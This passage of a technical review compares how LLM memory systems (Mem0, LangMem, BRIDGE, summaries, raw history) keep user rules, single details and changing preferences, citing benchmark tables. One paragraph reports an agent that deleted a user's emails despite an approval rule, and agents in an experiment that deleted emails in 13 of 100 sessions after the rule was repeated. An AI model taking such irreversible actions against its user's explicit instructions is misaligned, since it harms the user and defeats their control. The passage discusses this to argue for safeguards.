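- LangMem also stores extracted notes, but labels each one with a type, such as "preference" or "project constraint", and records the evidence for it.
- Graphiti stores a graph of facts with the dates between which each was valid.
- BRIDGE is Liu and colleagues' own mix of three verbatim blocks and seven notes per request. A block is usually one session.

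All four used GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, and a model from another company graded the responses. The last column is a reference in which GPT-5 read the whole history.

| What the response depends on | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | GPT-5, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule stated once | 40% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| A ban stated once | 75% | 90% | 65% | 55% | 95% |
| A rule stated once, after five turns | 55% | 75% | 70% | 40% | 95% |
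| A coding style shown by example | 46% | 47% | 76% | 81% | 95% |
| A procedure shown by example | 50% | 55% | 49% | 88% | 84% |

LangMem did best on all the stated rules, and BRIDGE did best on both kinds of pattern. In the rate-limiting scenario, the reader with BRIDGE wrote a working password-reset endpoint without a rate limit and suggested adding one at the end. The grader counted this as a violation. The reader with LangMem included the limit and mentioned the project's constraints. BRIDGE had recorded the rule as one phrase in a note about the timeline of an outage, whereas LangMem had stored it as a separate item.

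Storing separate items also hurts LangMem on procedures. In one scenario, an engineer handles four incidents, each time by pulling the error logs, tracing a failing request, checking other services, rolling back a recent change and alerting the team responsible. The engineer never says "this is how we handle incidents", so there is no statement for LangMem to extract. BRIDGE's notes describe each session as a whole, so they preserve the order of the steps. BRIDGE did about as well on procedures when Liu and colleagues removed the raw text and left only the notes, so its advantage here doesn't come from the raw text. Rewriting LangMem's instructions to look for repeated steps raised its pass rate on procedures from 53.5% to 67.4% in a single run, still well short of BRIDGE.

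With 20 scenarios, one result changes the score on a rule probe by five points, and Liu and colleagues don't interpret differences below about 15. The main contrast is much larger. Over four runs, LangMem averaged 79% on stated rules and BRIDGE 43%, while on procedures LangMem averaged 58% and BRIDGE 89%. The order was the same in 87 further scenarios from hospitals, legal work and finance, and with two other readers. With two graders that scored more leniently, the gap on stated rules was still 35 to 40 points, but BRIDGE's lead over the next-best system on procedures fell from 33 points to 16 with one grader and 4 with the other.

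Under the cost-weighted rule, if the constraint matters for 1% of requests and $C = 50$, raising the hit rate from 35% to 80% makes LangMem's notes the better choice even if they also raise the misapplication rate by up to 23 percentage points. The actual increase is unknown because every request in the study's probes calls for the remembered rule, so the pass rates measure only the hit rate $h$ and not the misapplication rate $m$.

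### When similar rules compete

LangMem's lead depended on having few similar items in the history. Liu and colleagues made the rule probe harder in two steps, keeping the same rules and requests. They first lengthened each history from 10 sessions to 24 with unrelated material. Then they replaced that material with sessions on topics close to the rule. These are the pass rates on the 18 scenarios they could compare across all three versions:

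| History | LangMem | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 83.3% | 38.9% |
| 24 sessions, extra ones unrelated | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| 24 sessions, extra ones on similar topics | 42.9% | 43.8% |

The intervals are wide (from 15% to 69% for LangMem in the last row), so the size of the fall is uncertain. A fall is plausible, though, because LangMem gives the reader at most 20 notes per request. Once the store holds many notes about endpoints and security, the one that matters may not be among those 20, or may not stand out. BRIDGE's lead on procedures also shrank, but didn't disappear, when Liu and colleagues made that probe harder.

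The result matters because real histories look more like the last row. A backend engineer talks about endpoints all the time, and the analyst's history is full of remarks about files and clients, only one of which is a rule.

### The reader had the rule and didn't apply it

Liu and colleagues found that on the original rule probe, BRIDGE retrieved the block containing the rule in all 20 scenarios but still failed 13 of them. In 12 of those 13, the reader had the rule in the user's original words. The rule was one remark among many in ten blocks of text, and the reader didn't treat it as an instruction.

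They then added a step in which a model reads the notes on the retrieved blocks, picks out at most six standing instructions ("always", "never", team policies, bans), and puts them in a labelled list at the top of the prompt. The stored and retrieved text stays the same.

| What the reader saw | Original rule probe | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE, unchanged | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| With a summary of "the most important points" on top | 40.0% | 66.7% |
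| With standing rules on top | 94.7% | 78.9% |

(The unchanged score is higher than the earlier 35% because it comes from a separate run.)

The middle row is a control that used the same extra step to write a general summary of the same notes. That summary did not help on the original probe. The step that asked specifically for standing rules led to 18 passes out of 19, compared with 10 out of 19 for unchanged BRIDGE. The general summary did help on the hardest version, so part of the gain there probably comes from having a short summary of any kind at the top.

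The comparison has one flaw. The heading above the standing rules included an instruction to apply them to the current request, while the heading above the general summary only labeled its contents as key points. That instruction may account for some of the improvement, though it partly repeated one in the reader's main prompt to apply remembered rules without being asked.

Keeping the raw text is therefore not enough, at least for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. GPT-5 passed 90% of the same scenarios when given the full history. That may be because GPT-5 is stronger, or because it was prompted to read everything, list the rules that apply and check its answer against them. Showing GPT-4.1-mini all ten blocks in the original words, instead of three, raised BRIDGE's pass rate by 13 points in each of two runs, a much smaller gain than from listing the rules.

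An older benchmark, PrefEval, also found that models often fail to use a preference stated in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a user states a preference at the start of a conversation, such as disliking jazz. After some unrelated chat, the user asks a question whose usual answer conflicts with that preference, such as what to do in New Orleans. With ten turns in between (about 3,000 tokens), most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

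In a short conversation, adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on restaurant questions from 7% to 91% and o1-preview's from 50% to 98%. Gemini could therefore find the preference, but rarely used it without the reminder. After 300 turns, o1-preview still scored 98% with the reminder, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%.

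These models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. PrefEval also tests only whether a model follows a preference, not whether it ignores one that doesn't apply, as Lu and colleagues point out in *PairPref*. A reminder that raises $h$ might also raise $m$, and PrefEval would measure only the benefit.

### Listing standing rules separately

A summary has limited room for everything it must cover, so it will often leave out a constraint. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping constraints in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for constraints. The system adds any that are found to the list and attaches the whole list to the new summary after every compaction.

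The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of conversation. In ordinary chats, summaries kept fewer than 40%, even with an instruction to "preserve every user-provided session-level constraint" added to the prompt. Reading one message at a time is probably easier than finding one sentence in 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary summarisers did far better on short conversations, keeping up to about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens.

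The effect on behaviour was just as large. Wang and colleagues had a model choose between two actions, only one of which respected the constraint. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, which is close to chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens, so the list adds little time to a session.

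A separate list also suits a memory that lasts for months. For the analyst, the entry could read "Never put client names in files, including file names (stated once, request 17)". The words "including file names" are an interpretation that a careful system would check with the analyst, because the request to export a separate file for each client depends on it. From "stated once", a later summariser can see that the line has only one source and that dropping it would be permanent. The list should also have its own space allowance, so that it doesn't shrink whenever the summary needs room for something more common.

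Whether a rule belongs on the list depends more on the harm from breaking it than on its wording. "Never" and "always" are useful signs, but a user may also say "never use bullet points", and breaking that rule is only a nuisance. If every such remark goes on the list, the client-name rule ends up among dozens of lines about formatting, which is roughly the situation in which LangMem lost its lead. A summariser can estimate the harm by predicting what would happen if the assistant broke the rule and the user didn't notice. Breaking the client-name rule might breach a contract, while using bullet points would do little harm.

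A longer list also gives the reader more chances to apply a rule in the wrong place. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured this, and models already tend to use stored preferences where they don't belong. Each entry therefore needs to state its scope on the same line, as a conditional preference does. A request to list the clients' names in the chat, with no file involved, is a good test of the client-name rule's scope.

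A line in the prompt is weak protection against actions that nobody can undo. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote the approval rule into a memory file that survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. That addresses forgetting, but the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions just after the user had repeated the rule. An email tool that blocks deletions until the user presses a button doesn't depend on what the model remembers.

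## Tastes for particular items and exact details

The analyst's two rejections of a charting library matter less than the client-name rule. If the assistant uses the library anyway, the analyst only has to ask for another chart. But a reader given only a description of the analyst's general taste can't tell which library to avoid.

A simple model of taste shows why. Suppose a user's liking for item $i$ is

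$$u_i = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{f}_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists the item's features (a wine's price and grape, say), $\mathbf{w}$ is how much the user cares about each feature, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the features don't explain. A summary can describe $\mathbf{w}$ in a few words, and a reader that knows about wine can then estimate the first term for bottles the user never mentioned. It can't estimate $\varepsilon_i$. If these leftovers are unrelated to one another, knowing nine of them doesn't help with the tenth, so ten leftovers need ten entries. For the shopper who likes layered reds but rejects Penfolds, the summary has to name Penfolds.

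The features a summary describes determine what counts as a leftover. If the analyst rejected the library because its charts are hard to edit, the line "wants charts that are easy to edit" would cover it and similar libraries. But the analyst gave no reason, and a summariser that guesses one may rule out libraries the analyst likes, so it is safer to record the library's name.

A summary can easily fit one name, but a history contains many such details, and each will rarely matter. Suppose there are 100 of them, each relevant to one request in 500. Leaving out any one affects 0.2% of requests, but leaving out all of them can affect 20%. A summariser that judges the details one at a time could have a good reason to drop each one and still produce a poor summary.

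### Feldman's argument for memorising single examples

Similarly, accurate image classifiers often memorise the labels of odd training examples, and Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this can be necessary. Pictures of birds, for example, fall into many subgroups by species, angle and background, and most subgroups are rare. A training set therefore includes many subgroups with only one example each. If the classifier can't infer the label of one of these examples from the rest of the training set, it has to memorise the label to do well on other pictures in that subgroup.

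Some of these single examples are outliers from subgroups so rare that they will hardly ever come up again. Others come from subgroups with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are common enough to be worth learning. A learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise the outliers as well to learn the useful ones.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. In the simplest version, where each subgroup is a single point,

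$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[k_1],$$

where $k_1$ is the number of examples that appear once in the training set and that the learner still gets wrong. The price per example is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a point. This fraction is the average frequency of a point, given that it appeared exactly once in $n$ examples.

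Feldman works out an example with 50,000 points and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, where the $i$-th most common point has a frequency proportional to $1/i$ (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the training examples appear only once, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its error. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, whose error is about 15% with ten classes. If hardly any points have frequencies near $1/n$, memorising examples that appear only once gains almost nothing.

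The uncertainty about single examples also applies to a user's history. One remark about a restaurant isn't enough for a summariser to distinguish a lasting favourite from a passing mention. If it keeps only what the user has said twice, it leaves out passing mentions but also loses every favourite that came up once. Suppose the analyst's 60 requests contain 20 details that each appear once, and each detail has on average a 1 in 120 chance of mattering to a new request. That is half of 1 in 60, close to the ratio in Feldman's example. Together, the details would matter for about one new request in six.

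Feldman's model has no penalty for memorising an example, whereas every line in a prompt takes up space and gives the LLM another detail it could misapply. His argument therefore supports keeping the original record where the system can search it, but not sending all of it with every request. The theorem also applies only when the rest of the data doesn't reveal the answer, and an LLM can use its general knowledge to guess many preferences that a new classifier could not.

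People's choices are also noisier than the labels in most image datasets, so two unexplained rejections of a library are weak evidence of a lasting dislike. In Feldman's extended model, ignoring an example does less harm when its observed label is only slightly more likely to be right than the next most likely label. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising errors can make a model worse when the data is very noisy, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

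Feldman also uses the theory to explain why compressing a model reduces its accuracy most on rare subgroups. By analogy, a short summary should lose more accuracy for users with unusual tastes than for typical users, which fits the losses on atypical preferences in PersonaMem-v2.

### Original passages against extracted notes

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) measured how much detail a model loses when it rewrites a history as notes. The experiment used one pipeline and changed only the stored text. In one version, the system cut the conversation into overlapping passages of 512 characters and stored them unaltered. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read 40 turns at a time and wrote notes labeled by type, such as decisions, key facts and personal attributes, each with a short quotation from the source. In both versions, the system retrieved 30 candidates, a second model picked the best 15,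 GPT-4o answered the question from them, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answer.

The tests were LoCoMo, which has ten long conversations between two speakers, and LongMemEval-S, the standard version of LongMemEval. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 699 LoCoMo questions and 500 LongMemEval-S questions.

| What the system stored | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 43.9 | 67.4 |
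| Extracted notes | 28.0 | 45.4 |
| Extracted notes, up to 60 per question | 29.2 | 47.4 |
| Both | 42.5 | 64.6 |
| Full history, no search | 59.9 | 60.6 |

(The last figure for LongMemEval-S comes from that benchmark's own paper, which used a different judge.)

The notes did much worse on both tests. They are shorter than the passages, so 15 notes give the reader only about half as much text, but raising the limit to 60 notes recovered just one or two points. The gap remained at least 14 points when An removed the overlap between passages, changed the search method or extracted notes from whole sessions. It grew to 20.7 points when a Claude model wrote the notes and answered the questions.

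Notes performed worst relative to passages on simple factual questions. On 841 LoCoMo questions that a single fact could answer, which the table leaves out, accuracy was 82.6% with passages and 49.3% with notes. To see why, An looked at 58 questions that the system answered correctly only with passages. The fact was missing from every note in 29% of them, and in another 40% it appeared only in a field of surrounding text, not as its own note.

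Splitting the text into small pieces accounts for just over half of the gap between the notes and the longer passages. A store of single sentences in their original words beat the notes by 5.7 points but did 6.6 points worse than the passages. In a test by An, randomly deleting words or parts of words from the passages lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 9.0% as the share of text kept fell to a fifth. This is weaker evidence about notes than the sentence test, because random deletion garbles a passage in a way that a well-written note does not.

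A summary can lose an important word even when it keeps the topic. In An's opening example, a user says "Please use type hints everywhere" near the start of a 50-turn programming discussion. (Type hints are labels in code that state what kind of value something holds.) A summary might record that the user prefers type hints but omit "everywhere". An assistant that reads it could add hints to the main functions, skip the small ones and seem to have followed the preference.

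An tested this with facts planted in artificial conversations. The system reproduced the exact expected answer 91% of the time with the original wording, but only 14% of the time with a rolling summary. Exact matching rejects paraphrases such as "wants type hints throughout", but a more lenient match raised the summary's score only to 19%. The extracted notes scored 93% on this probe because each one included a quotation. So a system that stores notes can still preserve exact wording if it quotes the right words.

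The notes clearly did better than the passages on one test, which required combining two or three planted facts to answer questions such as why someone made a particular decision. The system passed 81.0% of these questions with notes and about 25% with passages, while a simpler retrieval system passed 55.5%. However, each planted fact matched exactly one note, which rarely happens in ordinary conversation, and the notes had no such advantage on the multi-step questions in LoCoMo or LongMemEval-S. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, the system correctly declined to answer 15.0% of the time with notes and 6.5% with passages.

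All of these tests measure whether a system can recall facts, and An lists personalisation among the uses that remain untested. A question such as when someone joined a support group has a single answer in the text. To predict which chart the analyst will prefer, a system must also decide which facts matter and how much weight to give them, so it can recall every library the analyst rejected and still predict the wrong chart.

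### Choosing films, books and restaurants

Research on recommendation is closer to the problem of predicting choices. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) asked 153 people to describe the films they liked and to name five. A language model then ranked films for each person, and the researchers compared its ranking with that person's own ratings. On 20 randomly chosen films, the model scored 0.650 using the descriptions, 0.636 using the five titles and 0.640 using both, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

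The descriptions and the lists of five films appear to tie, but neither gave the model much information. Ranking the films by popularity alone scored 0.624, and the margins of error are about 0.03. Many descriptions were as general as liking comedies because they are fun to watch with friends, and five titles are too few to make a history. The descriptions were quicker to produce, taking people about a minute, while choosing five films took almost three.

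Reviews give a model more information than titles do. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, had models predict ratings from either a user's reviews of five items or a general description that the same model wrote from those reviews. The original reviews gave better predictions. Review text also helped when the reviewed films were unlike the new one, which suggests that the parts of a user's taste that the simple model doesn't explain are not entirely unrelated to each other. A complaint about one film's ending may help predict how the user will rate other films, but a general description is likely to omit it.

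*LettinGo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared raw records with summaries from untrained and trained models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used each type of input to predict whether 2,000 users would like, dislike or feel neutral about an item. The table gives its accuracy.

| What the reader received | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten recent records | 45.0 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
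| A longer list of raw records | 51.0 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Untrained summary, better of two prompts | 48.1 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| Trained summary and ten recent records | 51.8 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The raw records beat summaries from an untrained summariser on all three datasets, although neither was consistently better with an older Llama 2 model. After training, the summaries beat the raw records on Yelp and Amazon Books, while the 0.8-point difference on MovieLens could be chance. As in PLUS, the summariser learned to prefer summaries that led to correct predictions.

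The trained summaries also name particular items. The printed example for Yelp lists restaurants such as In-N-Out Burger and Rockfire Grill, and the one for books mentions *Star Wars* and *Deus Ex*. A summary can therefore include specific tastes when its format allows it, though it isn't clear how much these names contribute to the gain. *DUET* (2026) also found that learned summaries predict ratings better than sentences copied from the history.

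On a real streaming service, whether viewing history or a written summary worked better depended on how people watched. In *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) studied 10,000 users and a catalogue of about 240,000 titles. They represented each user by either the average embedding of the titles that user had watched or the embedding of an LLM-written summary of the same history. A ranking model then predicted what the user would watch next.

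About 82% of users later returned to at least one title from their history. For them, the top ten recommendations included 32% less of what they watched when the system used a written summary instead of an average of their watched titles. For the other users, who watched only new titles, the summary's recommendations included 19% more. That gain isn't statistically significant, but the summary also scored higher on a measure that rewards good ordering, and that difference is significant. The average stays close to the watched titles, which helps when people rewatch them, while a summary describes themes that new titles may share. But the average also compresses the history, so the study doesn't test a language model that reads the whole list.

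Summaries also made the recommendations more alike across users. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten fell by about 80%, and the recommended titles were more popular. A companion paper, *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026), suggests that LLMs have richer associations with popular titles because people write more about them online. *EchoTrace* (2026) found that a few attributes and genres dominate the user profiles that LLMs write. If a summary pulls a user towards what many people like, their unusual favourites are among the first details it loses.

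Raw lists can also seem more informative than they are. In Wanyan, Ma and colleagues' *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini predicted film ratings with an average error of 1.09 points from recent titles, 1.12 from a written profile, and 1.10 with no information about the user. On the books dataset, the model gave almost everything between 3 and 5 stars when it had only raw titles or no information, which keeps the average error low but reveals little about the individual's tastes.

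### When every option fits the user's general taste

Most recommendation tests include wrong options that the user would never consider, so a rough idea of the user's taste is enough to rule them out. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, built from 5,648 shopping sessions on a video platform. The model receives the user's history and an early, vague search such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and must pick the product the user bought from about 14 that the user looked at in that session.

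GPT-5.2 picked the right product 95.9% of the time when the alternatives were chosen at random. When the alternatives were products the user had viewed, it was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 23.8% without any history. On a sample of 100 sessions, people were right 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 25% of the time, so the task is hard but the model could still improve.

On 500 sessions, Yang and colleagues replaced the raw history with a list of preferences that GPT-5.2 had extracted from it.

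| What the reader received | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.4% |
| Extracted preferences | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The list helped two readers slightly and made no difference to GPT-5.2. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the two gains could be due to chance. The extractor also had an advantage over most summarisers because it was given the search query, though not the products.

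The history still seems to be of some use. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the histories, accuracy fell by about two points for both models they tested. A specialised shopping model trained on past searches and purchases improved from 14.1% to 25.9% when it received the user's history. General models seem to gain little from either form, perhaps because they can't identify which past purchase bears on a choice between two similar moisturisers. Price, promotions and stock also affect what people buy, and no record of taste can predict those.

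Summaries are more useful for predicting survey answers than purchases, because survey answers mostly follow from broad attitudes, which don't determine which of 14 moisturisers someone buys. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it answer survey questions as each participant. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews worked almost as well as the full transcripts.

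### Keeping notes and the original text

A system can keep the original text when it writes notes. In the experiment by An, a store with both notes and passages scored 1.4 points lower than one with passages alone on LoCoMo and 2.8 points lower on LongMemEval-S. Neither difference is statistically significant, so adding notes had no detectable effect. Notes and passages shared the same 15 places in the prompt, which may be why the combination didn't help.

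Storing the original text is cheap, but answering from passages of it cost 65% more per question than answering from notes. The passages led to more correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at \$12.5 for passages and \$11.9 for notes.

Notes can also serve as an index. Lewis (2026), in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, used a model to shorten one developer's 14,340 exchanges with a coding assistant from an average of 371 tokens each to 38. The system searches these notes but returns the original exchange. On average, only 27% of an exchange's most distinctive terms, such as error messages and file paths, survived in its note.

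Lewis scored each search by how high the first relevant result appeared, with 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The best search of the original text averaged 0.745, and the best search of the notes averaged 0.717. Combining a keyword search of the original text with an embedding search of the notes scored 0.759. The improvement is small and comes from 201 queries about one person's history, but the pairing makes sense because keyword search depends on the exact names that notes tend to drop, while a short note gives an embedding fewer irrelevant words to represent.

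A prompt can also combine a summary with a few original examples. Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, using a small model that could read only 512 tokens. When predicting which paper a researcher would cite, the model was right 70.9% of the time with four of the researcher's past papers and 74.3% of the time with one past paper and a summary. For writing headlines in a journalist's style, four past articles worked slightly better than one article and a summary. A journalist's exact phrasing is harder to describe in a summary than a researcher's general interests, and easier to show with examples.

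The analyst's summary could include the note "Rejected this charting library twice, no reason given", with the library's actual name and links to both exchanges. The reader can then avoid the library by default. If the analyst asks for a kind of chart that only this library can draw, the system can fetch the two exchanges and check whether the analyst objected to the library or to those particular charts.

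## Preferences that change over time

An accurate note about a rejected charting library can become wrong within a year of the system writing it. The analyst's preferred spelling changed sooner, at request 40.

Most tastes are fairly steady, at least over a few weeks. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, traced 1,554 interests through 30 days of social media activity. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 8% grew and about 1% rose briefly. The users are synthetic, each drawn from the pooled activity of about ten real people with similar interests, so some of the changes may come from the pooling. A summary that never changed would still be right about most of these interests after a month, so it could score well on average while failing on every interest that had changed.

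### Four kinds of change

The analyst's change in spelling is a reversal, where a new preference replaces its opposite. A summary written at request 39 would list British spelling and be out of date one request later. A new summary based on the majority of requests would stay wrong until request 79. One that tries to cover everything may read "uses both British and American spelling", which doesn't show which one the analyst wants now. The raw history contains the answer, but the reader has to notice that the American requests all come after the British ones. If the system retrieves only a few excerpts without their dates, the reader can't see that order.

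A preference that drifts gradually has no turning point. Suppose the analyst's preferred length for a short answer falls steadily from 300 words to 100 over the 60 requests. A summariser that averages these lengths writes "about 200 words", twice what the analyst now wants. Most examples in the raw history are also too long, and the analyst never announces a change.

An assistant can keep acting on a temporary need after it has ended, whether it reads a summary or the full history. The analyst might ask for greyscale charts because a report due at the end of March has to go to a printer. If the summary says "prefers greyscale charts" without a date or a reason, the assistant may still be removing the colour in June. The raw history includes the reason, but probably no message saying that the need is over. The greyscale requests may even be the latest ones about charts, so a reader that always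 follows the most recent statement would get the charts wrong, even though it gets the spelling right.

Users can also withdraw something they said. Suppose the analyst mentions looking for a new job and later asks the assistant not to bring it up. A summary may keep the job search and drop the request, which may be why summaries did so badly on requests to forget in PersonaMem-v2. The raw history contains both, but it shows the reader the unwanted information every time. Deleting or overwriting the old entry doesn't fully solve the problem. Lu and colleagues point out that it erases the difference between a preference that changed and one the user only withdrew.

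Often the user never mentions the old preference again. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, they say they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bike for this week's commute. A summariser that checks only its existing notes on injuries would find nothing to update.

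Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases and wrote three questions for each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one wrongly assumes that it does (for example, by asking for a bike maintenance plan), and one is an ordinary request that depends on the change. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. Systems often found the later message but still answered as if nothing had changed. The broken leg is also temporary, so a system that deleted the note about cycling would be wrong once the leg healed.

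### When each summary comes from the last one

A summary has to change when the user does, and many systems update it by rewriting the previous version. The memory system that Jiang and colleagues built for PersonaMem-v2 splits a history into chunks and computes

$$M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1}),$$

where $C_i$ is the new chunk, $M_{i-1}$ the old summary, $M_i$ the new one and $f$ the model that writes it. The model never sees an earlier chunk again. If the analyst's assistant did this every ten requests, the rule about client names might go as follows:

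1. After request 20, the summariser reads the rule in request 17 and writes "never put client names in files".
2. After request 30, it sees only that line and ten new requests. To make room, it shortens the line to "careful with client names".
3. After request 40, it merges the line with a remark about passwords, which gives "works with confidential data".
4. After request 50, the new requests have nothing to do with confidentiality, so it drops the line.

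Each step is a reasonable edit of the text the summariser is given, but after the second step the summariser can no longer recover the rule.

After request 50, the summariser sees "British spelling" in the old summary and ten requests in American spelling. The old summary doesn't record whether the British preference came from three requests or 39, or how recent they were, so the summariser has little basis for judging whether the change will last.

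Du calls the gradual loss of uncommon details "summarization drift". A small calculation shows how quickly it can add up. If a detail survives each round with probability $p$ and the rounds are independent, it survives $n$ rounds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$ and ten rounds,

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

A summariser that keeps 90% of the details each round has about a third of them left after ten rounds. To have 90% left, it would need to keep about 99% each round.

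The rounds are probably not independent, since some details are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of the details always survive and the other half survive each round with probability 0.8. The summariser still keeps 90% of the details in the first round, but after ten rounds 55% remain, compared with 35% if the rounds were independent. That 55% includes all the safe details but only 11% of the fragile ones. If the fragile details are the ones users mention once, the average retention rate is a poor guide to how many of them survive.

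The rule losses that Salle and colleagues recorded on ProgramBench between the first and thirtieth summaries work out to roughly 6% of the surviving rules per round. In PersonaMem-v3, where the model wrote its own memory and could add, edit, remove or merge lines, each update dropped or reworded about 14.4% of the lines. If all those lines had been lost, only 21% would be left after ten updates, but most of the ideas survived in other words. The final memory contained 83.1% of the ideas with a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 63.2% at 2,048 tokens and 90.8% at 8,192. Rewording can turn a strict rule into a vague one, though it does little harm to a preference such as "likes hiking".

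Training can also teach a model what to keep in its memory. The PersonaMem-v2 system rewrites a memory of at most 2,048 tokens eight times over a 32,000-token history. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether the final memory led to a good answer. They trained another copy of the model to answer from the full history. The copy with the memory scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions and 60.7% on open-ended ones, while the copy with the full history scored 53.8% and 56.0%.

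So eight rounds of rewriting did no visible damage overall. The multiple-choice difference could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The training questions also came from the same process as the test questions, which helped the model learn what later questions would ask about. Jiang and colleagues don't report separate scores for preferences that changed, so we can't tell from this result whether the memory handles them well.

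Another way to avoid accumulated loss is to write every summary from the original record, as HabitusMem does. A detail then has the same 90% chance of being included in the tenth summary as in the first, and a detail missing from one summary can appear in the next. But the log eventually gets too long for the summariser to read in full, so someone has to choose which part to keep. For PersonaMem-v2, Lu and colleagues keep the beginning, which can leave out preferences that changed late.

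### Full history against maintained records

The raw history records every change in order, so it might predict evolving preferences better than a summary does. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao et al., 2025) introduced PersonaMem, the first benchmark in the series, to test how well models follow such changes. It uses GPT-4o to simulate 20 people whose preferences change for stated reasons, such as someone who gives up Italian food after discovering a gluten allergy. Each history has 10, 20 or 60 sessions, and the longest reach about a million tokens. Each question has four possible replies, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant information.

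Jiang and colleagues tested fifteen models on histories of up to 128,000 tokens, and the best was right about 52% of the time. The models averaged 62% when the reply had to describe how a preference had changed, but only 43% when it had to reflect the latest preference. This gap is odd because describing the whole change requires identifying the latest preference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through the changes one by one makes the model reason through them, which an ordinary request doesn't prompt it to do.

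Later systems do much better on the same benchmark. *RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.0% for its memory system and 51.9% for the plain model, both using GPT-4.1. The plain model had only the conversation in its context window, in the version with up to 128,000 tokens. Its score matches the 52% that GPT-4.1 got with the full history in the original tests, so this is a comparison with raw history.

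RGMem extracts facts and conclusions from the conversation and groups them under fixed topics such as travel. It writes a two-part description of each topic, covering the user's usual pattern and recent signs that conflict with it. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the five most relevant facts, 30 conclusions and up to three topic descriptions. The retrieved text came to about 7,100 tokens with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. RGMem therefore selects from both extracted notes and summaries based on the question.

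The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4.1.

| What the reader received | Latest preference | How it changed | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.6 | 67.2 | 51.9 |
| LangMem | 70.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 54.3 | 60.4 |
| A-Mem | 77.8 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| MemoryOS | 77.8 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| RGMem | 85.1 | 70.9 | 74.0 |

All five memory systems beat the full history on the latest preference, by 19 to 33 points. On how the preference had changed, the full history beat every system except RGMem. GPT-4.1 could evidently use the raw record to retell a change but had trouble acting on the result. (In CUPID, some models did better on changed preferences than on stable ones, perhaps because the change was recent, so the weakness may depend on how much text comes between the change and the request.)

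For the newer models in PersonaMem-v3, whether a written memory or the full history works better for temporary needs depends on the task. One task asks a question after a need has expired and checks whether the model still relies on that need. GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% with its own written memory and 73.1% with the full history of about 400,000 tokens, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67.4% and 63.7%. In a second task, the model ranks posts both before and after a need expires, so it must use the need first and ignore it later. The full history did better on this task, scoring 56.4 against 46.2 for GPT-5.5 and 51.3 against 44.9 for Gemini. The results may differ because a memory that never recorded a need, or removed it early, would do well on the first task and badly on the second.

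### Fifteen months of changes

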